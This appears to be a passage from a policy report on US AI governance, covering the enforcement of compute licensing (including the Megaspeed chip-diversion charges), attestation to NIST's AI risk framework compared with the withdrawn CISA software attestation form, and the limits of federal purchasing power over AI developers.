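Suspending training is probably the most useful of these. Hospitals and banks depend on finished models, so a training run can stop for a month without affecting them. The suspension would mainly hurt the developer, which would have to restart from a saved copy, and the provider, which would lose the rent.

This doesn't work if the violation puts finished models at risk, for example if a provider has let intruders into the system that holds the weights. The regulator would then want the models moved. Congress could prepare for this by requiring each provider to keep a tested plan for transferring essential customers, much as large American banks must file plans for their own failure. The plan would be useful only if another licensed provider had spare capacity, which is doubtful while chips are scarce.

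### The Megaspeed charges

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. On 8 December 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, and two men they had first charged in March. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the three conspired to divert Nvidia-based servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and the case against the three has not gone to trial.

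The other two men are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, its former sales manager. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme involved more than $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. Shao allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, and coordinated the shipments to China. The indictment describes him as the owner of a Chinese electronics company affiliated with Megaspeed and the Chinese military.

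Two of the alleged methods matter for customer checks. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Shao allegedly used companies he owned to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes the March indictment, which alleges that the conspirators put non-working replicas of servers in warehouses in Southeast Asia so that compliance staff would believe the real machines, by then in China, had never left.

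Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Shao and Chang are fugitives. A fourth man, a former Super Micro contractor charged in March, pleaded guilty in October. Super Micro is not a defendant and blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its controls. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with export rules.

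In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

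Megaspeed apparently kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off, according to a Bloomberg finding relayed in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). A seller can refuse to deal with a customer directly, but it has much less control over what its other buyers do with their chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that any diversion probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

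If the allegations are true, checking the name on an order was close to useless, because the name belonged to a front company. Checking who was paying might have worked better. Prosecutors also accuse a co-founder of the manufacturer, so a very senior colleague may have had an interest in deceiving the compliance staff. That possibility is a good reason not to leave customer checks entirely to the seller.

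Inspectors would learn much more by testing servers than by counting them, and the tests could be fairly simple. A non-working replica can't draw the right amount of power, run a test program or return a code from a key built into a genuine chip.

The case is weaker evidence about a licence for American data centers. A provider in Virginia that rents out its machines keeps them in its own building and would notice if they disappeared. The alleged scheme depended on moving hardware across borders, so it mostly shows how hard the rules would be to enforce abroad.

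### Divided jobs and company-owned data centers

A customer could stay below a reporting threshold by dividing a job among several providers. Honest customers commonly use several providers too. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had large computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI had them with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, so no single provider could calculate either developer's total compute. Officials could easily find out the total, though, because very few companies buy compute on this scale.

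To detect customers who split a training run among providers, the regulator could require every provider to report its large customers' total computing use, then add up the totals for each customer. If the reporting threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a customer would have to divide a 10^26 FLOP run among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Congress could also ban splitting a job to avoid a report, as it did for cash transactions in 1986 after people began dividing their bank deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

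A licence that applied only to companies that rent out machines would not cover data centers that developers own, which would be the largest domestic gap. Three of the four companies behind the seven largest estimated training runs use their own facilities. Anthropic has mostly rented, but in November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for data centers built for its own needs.

Congress could close the legal gap by licensing whoever controls the hardware. But where there are no records from an outside host to compare with the licensee's, the regulator would need its own power meters, regular inspections, or both.

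### Resellers and shell companies

A provider may know its direct customer well without knowing who is using the machines. Reuters reviewed 110 entries from Megaspeed's internal records, covering about $13.3 billion in contracts, deposits, loans and other dealings in 2024 and 2025. Some entries overlap, so the total overstates the business. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carries the Reuters findings, lists a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba as a frequent customer. It also lists about $300 million of cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own Singaporean and Malaysian units. The customer in these agreements is another Megaspeed unit, so its name doesn't show who will use the compute.

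The amounts were large enough to matter for frontier AI. One order was for 2,362 servers with H100 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that is nearly 19,000 chips, or 25 times the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. Reuters could not establish which transactions went through or who ultimately used all the equipment.

It is also unclear which of the rentals would have broken the law. The government had long said that renting out computing power was not an export. The November rule makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". The smuggling charges concern hardware that allegedly went to China, not the rental of chips that stayed in Malaysia.

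Smuggling adds to the problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Even the low end of that range is half the size of the example cluster.

Duties on resellers would help enforce a licence. Licensed providers would be allowed to sell in bulk only to resellers that identify their own customers and require the same of anyone they sell to. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already places a similar duty on some chip exports. It lets exporters apply to ship certain chips to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access.

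A long chain of honest-looking resellers could still defeat such a duty. It would be stronger if the provider had to refuse service above a certain size when it couldn't name the final user. Resellers would then lose some legitimate business, because they don't like to tell their supplier who their customers are. They could instead give the names only to the regulator.

### Foreign data centers

About half of the world's data center capacity is outside the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, give these estimates for the end of 2026:

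| Region | Capacity |
|---|---|
| United States | 56 GW |
| China | More than 24 GW |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | About 15 GW |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | About 14 GW |
| Latin America | About 2 GW |

These figures include ordinary data centers as well as those built for AI, so they overstate the capacity available for frontier training. Still, the example cluster needs only about 0.1% of the 31 gigawatts outside the United States and China. A developer trying to avoid an American licence could find enough electricity in dozens of countries, but would have more trouble getting the chips.

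Chips also give the United States its greatest influence. It can require foreign buyers to follow licence-like conditions, as the November rule does for data centers serving Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule still applies to American chips after someone builds them into a foreign product, and it can bind a later owner who had no part in the original sale. It doesn't apply to a data center that uses only Chinese chips.

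Location checks could make such conditions easier to enforce. A chip exchanges signed messages with a server at a known place, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could check a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia, because a reply from Guangzhou, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

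In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. These checks would have worked well against the replica servers in the Super Micro case, because a dummy server can't reply to them. But a chip in Malaysia passes the check no matter who is renting it, so location checks can't replace customer checks.

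Agreements between countries would cover some of what chip rules miss. American agents generally can't inspect a foreign company without its government's consent. Singapore, for example, helped with the inspection of Megaspeed. A small group of countries that host large clusters could recognise each other's licences, share customers' computing totals and let each other's inspectors in. Britain, Japan and the Gulf states would be more useful members than a larger number of countries with few accelerators. China is the obvious gap, and an American licence could do little about it without a treaty.

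### Training spread over many sites

Splitting a training run across sites makes it harder to detect from any one of them. Large developers already do this openly. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network connecting its AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Because the same few companies control these sites, a regulator that adds up computing use by company would still see the whole run.

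Training over the ordinary internet, on machines with many different owners, would be much harder to supervise. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest projects of this kind used only about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. It also found that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. The rates seem unlikely to hold, because slow connections become a bigger handicap as models grow and a project would need ever more volunteers or rented machines. A regulator should still monitor this kind of training.

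How a rule counts sites also affects how easily companies can avoid it. The November export rule counts linked data centers together, so Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether theirs would count as linked, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. This is ordinary legal advice, but it suggests that companies will redesign their networks around the definition. They would gain less by doing so if the rule counted all the computing one customer uses, wherever the machines are.

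### What the Commerce bureau can handle

The Bureau of Industry and Security is small for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2024 and $235 million for fiscal 2026. The servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly worth more than ten times the bureau's annual budget. Its roughly 500 to 600 employees also oversee exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. As of 2023, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

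Enforcing a cloud licence domestically would be affordable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. If Congress required two at each of 40 frontier data centers, the bureau would need 80 inspectors. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $20 million a year, or about 9% of the bureau's 2026 budget, though the bureau might find it harder to hire them than to pay them.

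Foreign enforcement is harder to scale because officials have to find the facility, get the host government's consent, and trace ownership through several countries, often for a company that may have done nothing wrong. The bureau can still get results. The joint statement on Megaspeed reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and an eighteen-fold rise in export control penalties compared with the Biden years. Neither figure measures the share of smuggling that officials have caught.

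Criminal cases are also slow. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and prosecutors did not bring the first charges in the connected Super Micro case until March 2026, at least 14 months later. In that time, the example cluster could finish two runs of 10^26 FLOP and be well into a third. To stop a run before it ends, the bureau would need the power to suspend a job within days on reasonable suspicion, with a quick appeal for the developer. It would also need staff who understand data center records well enough to use that power sensibly.

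## What would a contractor attest to?

Under Microsoft's 2023 proposal, a company selling AI for consequential government decisions would declare that it meets a minimum standard for implementing NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework doesn't contain such a standard, and Microsoft left it to a future NIST office to write one. A declaration based on the framework alone would commit a company to very little, because two companies could manage risk differently and both truthfully say they follow it. Until January 2026, the federal government had a similar requirement for software security, and its form was much more specific.

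### The four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for any organization that builds, sells or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result the organization should achieve, often a process or a written record.

| Function | What the organization does | Subcategories | Example |
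|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what might go wrong | 18 | Staff define and document how people will oversee the system |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for those risks | 22 | Testers measure performance in conditions similar to actual use |
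| Manage | Decides which risks to treat, and responds to failures | 13 | Someone has the means and the duty to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways |

In the earlier example of a program that ranks applicants for housing aid, mapping would identify the danger that a wrong ranking leaves an eligible family without a home. The vendor could measure that danger by comparing the program's rankings with decisions by experienced caseworkers. Managing it would mean deciding whether the error rate is acceptable and giving families a way to appeal. Governing covers the arrangements that support the other three steps, such as which executive is responsible for the result. NIST expects organizations to repeat this work as a system and its uses change.

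### Why there is no pass mark

The framework is voluntary, and NIST lets users choose which categories and subcategories to apply. NIST says the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". A company that worked on ten of the 72 subcategories could therefore say it uses the framework.

Requiring all 72 subcategories wouldn't solve the problem, because NIST does not set a *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk an organization will accept. NIST tells organizations to follow any limits in existing laws or industry rules and, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. One subcategory then calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within that tolerance.

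Suppose one vendor tolerates a 20% error rate and its program wrongly rejects 15% of eligible families, so it is within its own limit. A more careful vendor sets a limit of 2% and has an error rate of 3%, so it fails. Requiring vendors to attest that they stayed within their own risk tolerance would favour the worse program.

Another subcategory calls for organizations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. This is sensible, since NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure many AI risks. But it also lets a company satisfy part of the framework by recording that it didn't test for something.

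This flexibility suits voluntary guidance, because a hospital and a video game studio need different limits, but it becomes a problem when the government makes the guidance a condition of sale. There was also little evidence in 2023 that following the framework made AI systems safer, and NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

Microsoft made both vague and firm promises in the 2023 blueprint. It promised to implement the framework over the summer so that all its AI services would benefit, and added that its internal standard was already closely aligned. An outsider would struggle to tell whether it kept that promise. It also promised that qualified experts from outside the product team would red-team every high-risk system, or attack it to find weaknesses, before deployment. An auditor could check this by asking for the experts' names, the dates and the reports.

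### The minimum bar Microsoft wanted

The blueprint does not say what minimum bar the new NIST program office would set. The office could probably start by picking a few of the 72 subcategories and specifying the evidence that would satisfy each one.

Microsoft also suggested that NIST write *profiles* for public-sector uses of critical decision systems. A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting, and NIST's examples include hiring and fair housing. A housing profile could specify which errors a vendor has to measure, and perhaps how many are acceptable. But NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so a profile could easily be as open-ended as the framework.

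Limiting the requirement to critical decision systems, such as the housing program, makes a firm bar more feasible. Officials can agree on what counts as a bad housing decision much more easily than on what counts as bad AI in general. The limit leaves out many other purchases, such as a tool that writes software for an agency, however capable the model inside it. It also creates disputes over which systems are covered. A chatbot that answers questions about benefits makes no decisions, but a wrong answer could persuade an eligible person not to apply. The agency should decide whether the rule covers a system, because a vendor that classified its own product could avoid attesting at all.

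A vendor may also know little about the model in its product. NIST warns that a developer may not be open about the risk measures it used, and that the company deploying a model may assess its risks differently. If the housing vendor built its program on another company's language model, it could attest to its own tests of the finished program but not to how the developer trained the model. The requirement would have to specify which company is responsible for what.

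Giving this job to NIST has a drawback. NIST mainly writes standards and guidance, and companies have good reason to help it when the result is optional. If its program office decided who could sell to the government, the same companies would have a reason to press for weak requirements.

### The software attestation

The closest precedent for Microsoft's proposal is a federal form for software producers. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the form to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers got into several federal agencies through a tampered update to widely used network software.

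President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-22-18, which told agencies to get an attestation from a software producer before using its product. The producer would attest that it followed practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which is separate from the AI framework. In June 2023, a second memorandum, M-23-16, postponed the deadlines until the government had a standard form and clarified which software did not need an attestation.

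The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the form. It went through two drafts, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*, and CISA and OMB released the final version on 11 March 2024. Agencies had until June to collect it for critical software and until September for the rest.

The producer's chief executive had to sign, or an employee whom the chief executive had designated and who had authority to bind the company. The signer could attest for the whole company, for particular products or for a specific version. In the draft wording reproduced in Chainguard's *CISA Secure Software Development Attestation Form (Draft)*, the signer declares that the company "presently makes consistent use" of the listed practices. There were four groups of them:

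- develop and build the software in secure environments, with measures such as separate systems for each stage, activity logs, multi-factor login and encryption;
- make a good-faith effort to keep the supply chain for source code trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable;
- keep records of where the code came from, including components from other companies;
- check for security flaws before each release and afterwards, fix them, and accept reports of flaws from outsiders.

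Some of these attestations are easy to verify. An inspector can find out fairly quickly whether a company's developers use multi-factor login. Others would be hard to disprove. Tidelift, a company that helps businesses manage open-source software, quotes the form as requiring records of code "to the greatest extent feasible", and a producer with poor records could argue that better ones weren't feasible.

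The form applied to software developed after 14 September 2022, the date of M-22-18, and to older products after a major version change. The first draft also covered products whose code changes continuously, as Crowell & Moring's *CISA Releases Draft Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* noted. An AI attestation would need a similar provision because a vendor can replace the model behind a service without changing anything the agency sees.

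Department of Homeland Security (2024) instructions list four exemptions:

- software that federal agencies develop themselves;
- open-source software that an agency obtains freely and directly;
- other companies' components inside a finished product;
- software that is free and publicly available.

Components were exempt, but the company selling the finished product still had to attest to the steps it had taken to reduce the risks of using them. A similar rule would be reasonable for a vendor that builds on someone else's AI model.

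A producer that couldn't attest to a practice could still sell to the government if it explained the gap and gave the agency a plan for closing it. It could also submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor instead of attesting for itself. Under guidance from the Department of Commerce (2024), the department's staff had to have a signed form, an extension or a waiver before awarding a contract for critical software, unless an exception applied.

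Nobody had to check most of the signed forms. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a change under which producers would send supporting evidence to CISA, and CISA would use it to check a sample of the attestations. President Trump removed these provisions in June, before CISA had put them into effect.

### Why the government dropped the mandate

On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, withdrew both memoranda in a two-page replacement, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He wrote that M-22-18 had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also wrote that the policy kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their needs and neglected the threat from insecure hardware.

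Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware, and each must now write its own policy for ensuring both are secure. They may keep using the attestation form, and may write contracts that entitle them to a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a product.

The main published objection is the loss of uniformity. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) warns that contractors can no longer rely on a single federal framework and will have to follow each agency's requirements. At worst, a company that sells one product to 24 agencies could face 24 sets of questions instead of signing one form. This objection concerns vendors' costs and doesn't show that the form made software safer. Not all vendors were happy with the old system either. The law firm Wiley's client alert, *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate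 in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), notes that the attestation requirement created some uncertainty.

Vought was probably right that the form was unproven, since there seems to be no published evidence that it reduced breaches. But agencies had been collecting it for less than two years, and the administration itself had cancelled the sample checks that might have provided some evidence. His objection to paperwork was also mainly to making it compulsory, since M-26-05 still recommends NIST's secure development practices as a resource.

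The claim that the form prevented tailored requirements is weaker. Mondaq's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors* notes that M-22-18 only encouraged agencies to use a standard form and let them ask for additional attestations or evidence. Agencies could therefore have combined a common minimum with tailored additions, although an agency with few security staff might have spent most of their time collecting forms. There was a real gap in hardware, but OMB could have filled it by extending the mandate. M-26-05 does little more about the gap than ask agencies for a policy and refer them to a voluntary framework from 2023.

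This makes an AI attestation harder to defend. The software form listed practices that engineers broadly agreed on, whereas the AI framework lets the company choose its own practices and limits. A critic could more justifiably call an AI attestation unproven and burdensome. The episode also supports Smith's decision in September 2023 to ask Congress for a statute, because federal contracting rules never included the software requirement and OMB could therefore end it with a memorandum.

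### A statement an agency could check

A vendor trying to sell the housing program might write: "We manage AI risk in line with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework." It would be very hard to show that this was false. Compare an invented statement about an invented product:

> On 14 September 2026 we tested HomeRank version 3.2 on the files of 4,000 applicants whom caseworkers had found eligible for housing aid. We had not used these files to build the program. HomeRank wrongly ranked 164 applicants (4.1%) below the cut-off for aid, against a contract limit of 5%. The error rate was 5.0% for applicants aged 62 or over and 3.8% for younger applicants, a gap of 1.2 percentage points against a limit of 2 points. A team that had not worked on the program ran the test. Dana Ruiz, our chief risk officer, reviewed the results and approved the release.

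This statement follows the framework more closely than the vague one. It corresponds to subcategories on documenting test data, measuring performance in realistic conditions, involving people other than the main developers, and making executives responsible. The contract sets the two limits, so the agency has supplied the pass mark that the framework lacks.

| Part of the statement | How the agency could check it | How sure it could be |
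|---|---|---|
| System and version | Compare the delivered program's digital fingerprint with the one in the test record | Almost certain |
| Test files | Match them against its own records of past applicants | Fairly sure, if the files came from the agency |
| Vendor had not used the files before | Inspect the vendor's development records | Not very sure |
| Date | Look at the test logs | Fairly sure, though someone could alter the logs |
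| Result | Repeat the test, or run a smaller one on new files | Fairly sure for the overall error rate |
| Separate test team | Interview the testers and see what else they worked on | Moderately sure |
| Responsible officer | Ask Ruiz to confirm the approval | Sure that she signed, less sure that she understood the test |

The agency could check the vendor's figure without repeating the whole test, by drawing a random sample of 400 new files from eligible applicants. If the true error rate is 4.1%, the sample should contain about 16 errors, and 95% of such samples would contain between roughly 9 and 24. If the agency found 30, the vendor's figure would be hard to believe, because chance alone would produce that many less than once in 500 tries. The vendor may not have lied, since this year's applicants may differ from those in the old files, but the agency would want to know in either case.

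The age gap is harder to verify. The vendor's 4,000 files include 1,000 from older applicants, with 50 errors, and 3,000 from younger ones, with 114 errors. With so few files, the estimated gap of 1.2 points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The true gap could be as large as 2.7 points, which is over the limit, even if everything in the statement is true. A good form would require vendors to report the margin of error or would set a minimum number of files for each group.

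The test also depends on the caseworkers' judgement. If they wrongly turned families away in the past, those families are missing from the 4,000 files, and the program could repeat the mistake without lowering its score. Whether 4.1% is good enough depends on how often caseworkers make the same error. If they wrongly reject 8% of eligible applicants, the program is an improvement, but if they wrongly reject 2%, it roughly doubles the number of wrongful rejections. The agency would need to measure the caseworkers' error rate before choosing a limit, and many agencies probably haven't.

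A specific statement can also mislead by what it omits. The vendor might have run five tests and reported only the best one. The agency could prevent this by choosing the files itself and keeping them secret until the test. The statement also covers only the risks that someone thought to test, so it leaves out, for example, whether an applicant could trick the program by wording an answer a certain way. It goes out of date when the vendor releases version 3.3. The software form partly addressed this by requiring producers to notify agencies if their attestation stopped being true.

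Even with these gaps, the specific statement is much more useful. An agency can act on it before anything goes wrong, and if the vendor lied, investigators would have a definite claim to compare with the records.

### Could a newer standard supply the bar?

The framework that Microsoft wanted companies to attest to is about to change. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* web page, the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to direct NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment, renamed the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. The graphic in the announcement still lists the same four functions. If a contract required only alignment with "the NIST framework", its meaning could change when the new version replaces the old one, so an attestation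 should name the version.

NIST has also published two more specific documents, a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The infrastructure profile could eventually be useful for systems that need Microsoft's safety brakes. Both profiles are guidance, though, and NIST describes the infrastructure profile as practices for operators "to consider".

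A firm standard looks closest in security. NIST is preparing AI *overlays*, which adapt Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. Martin Stanley of NIST discussed them in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Explains What's Next for Federal AI Standards*. FedRAMP takes its requirements from the same catalogue, so assessors already know how to test whether a company has a control in place. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that most of the organizations that had advised NIST on AI agents, including Microsoft and Amazon, wanted it to extend its existing frameworks in this way rather than create a new regime. A vendor could attest to each control, and an agency could have an assessor check a few, but even a very secure program can reject families it should accept.

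For performance, NIST is developing both a method and a service. The method, called the TEVV-Athlon Framework and released in draft in August 2026, has four stages for building a customised evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". The framework could make vendors' tests more rigorous, but vendors who design their own tests can still make them easy to pass.

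The service is more promising for an agency that wants to check a claim. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If vendors can't see the data beforehand, they can't tune a model to it, and an agency could confirm a score with NIST without running its own test. The agency would still have to decide what score was good enough, and a program like HomeRank would need a test built around housing decisions.

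For frontier models, an agency can't rerun the most important tests on a few hundred files. A developer might attest, for example, that its model gives little help to someone trying to build a weapon. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure *uplift*, or how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. With agreed methods, a developer could name the procedure it used and report a result that other experts could interpret. Most agencies that buy AI couldn't repeat such a study themselves, so they would have to rely on NIST or an outside laboratory to check it.

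## How far does federal buying power reach?

The federal government needs only months, and no new law, to change what AI vendors promise its agencies. It has much less influence over how developers build frontier models, because direct federal purchases appear to be a tiny part of the leading developers' revenue and purchasing rules don't bind companies that sell nothing to the government. As of December 2026, the main federal purchasing rules mostly concern data, accuracy, political neutrality and notice of changes. They do not require vendors to attest that they follow NIST's AI framework. In 2026 the Defense Department used its position as a buyer to demand that a developer drop restrictions on its AI.

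### The case for regulating through purchasing

In its 2023 blueprint, Microsoft argued that procurement rules based on the NIST framework could "accelerate momentum" on AI safety. Speed is the best-supported part of the argument. The General Services Administration (GSA) published the first draft of an AI contract clause on 6 March 2026. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the clause was due to take effect on 19 October, about seven and a half months after the draft, with changes that industry groups had requested. Congress still hasn't passed the attestation statute that Smith asked the Senate for in September 2023.

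Supporters also expect the rules to spread to private customers, because a supplier would rather build one product than two. This happened with Energy Star, a standard for low power use. In 1993 President Clinton told agencies to buy computers that met the standard, and by the end of the decade most new computers did. But that was an easy case, since the feature cost little and saved buyers money on electricity.

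AI vendors have less reason to sell everyone the same thing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a separate version of Anthropic's model for national security customers. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

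Developers can cheaply change filters, hosting and usage terms for each customer, so rules about those probably won't spread beyond government contracts. Rules about training or testing are more likely to spread, because training a second frontier model just for the government would be extremely expensive. The management practices in Microsoft's attestation would also be awkward to maintain for only one customer.

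A large buyer might also set a norm if private buyers copy its contracts. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that companies borrow the structure of the GSA clause, which combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. This is one blog post, so it is only weak evidence that the clause is influencing anyone else.

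### Federal money and developers' revenue

The government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, but there is no reliable official total for AI. Researchers at Brookings counted $675 million committed to AI contracts in the year to August 2023, a figure that is now badly out of date. The Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, but much of that was for drones and other vehicles.

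Contracts with the developers themselves are more informative. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year on average.

| Comparison | Amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, annual rate in April 2026 | More than $30 billion | About 0.3% |
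| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $40 billion | About 0.25% |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | About $13 billion | About 0.8% |

These shares leave out purchases by other agencies and sales through contractors, so the true federal share is higher, though probably still small. Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for some products. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models for $1 per agency for a year, and Google soon offered its own for 47 cents. A developer wouldn't change how it trains a model to protect that income, but it might to protect sales it hopes to make later.

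Exclusion can cost a developer far more than the lost contracts. When the government tried to cut off Anthropic in February 2026, in a dispute described below, it also told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that a full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times the most it could earn in a year from its defense agreement.

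The estimate comes from a company trying to persuade a judge that it had suffered serious harm, and it assumes a ban that the judge later found illegal. Still, it suggests that the government's greatest commercial leverage comes from influencing which suppliers its contractors choose. An ordinary attestation rule would use little of that leverage, because it would apply to the products agencies buy, not to every tool a contractor uses.

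### Companies that refuse or never sell

If a developer refused to sign an attestation, agencies could buy from someone else. This works well for routine software, which has many suppliers, but less well for the most capable models, which may have only one or two alternatives. In April 2026, weeks after the president had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, White House officials were discussing collaboration on its new model, Mythos. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had started using it. An agency that wants a model this much would be tempted to waive a safety condition, so buying power is probably weakest for the models that worry people most.

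A purchasing rule does not reach some companies, including start-ups with only private customers, foreign laboratories, and developers that give their models away. The government might still use an open-weight model, because a contractor can download one and build a product on it. But the contractor may have no agreement with the developer, and so no way to require an attestation from it.

This problem came up repeatedly in the comments on GSA's June draft. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, asked GSA to fix obligations for developers of open-weight models that it called unworkable (PSC 2026). Nvidia wanted obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely takes this approach. A contractor has to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

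A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company and never sees what agencies type into it might therefore have no obligations to the government under the clause. That is reasonable for a rule about protecting data, but it would be a serious gap in a rule about model safety.

### The federal rules now in force

The main rules cover large language models (LLMs), the type of model behind ChatGPT. The White House does not appear to have withdrawn the order or either memorandum in the table.

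| Rule | What vendors have to state or accept | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22, an OMB memorandum of April 2025 on buying AI | Contract terms that stop them from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent; information that agencies need to manage risk | Covers solicitations issued since about October 2025 |
| The July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" | That their LLMs seek the truth and are ideologically neutral, which they can show partly through documents such as system prompts and test results | In force; agencies apply it through contracts |
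| M-26-04, an OMB memorandum of December 2025 that implements the order | At a minimum, an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs | Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Terms on data, accuracy and oversight, with prompt notice of violations and harmful changes | In effect since 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking |

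M-25-22 has a companion memorandum, M-25-21, which comes closest to Microsoft's idea of critical decision systems. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects on people and arrange human oversight. These duties fall on the agency, which must get the necessary evidence from the vendor. A vendor can therefore face different questions from each agency, as it now does for software security. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

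The GSA clause is the newest and most specific of these rules. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its contracting rules that can take effect before a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately. It covers AI that the government buys, but generally not tools that a contractor uses only internally.

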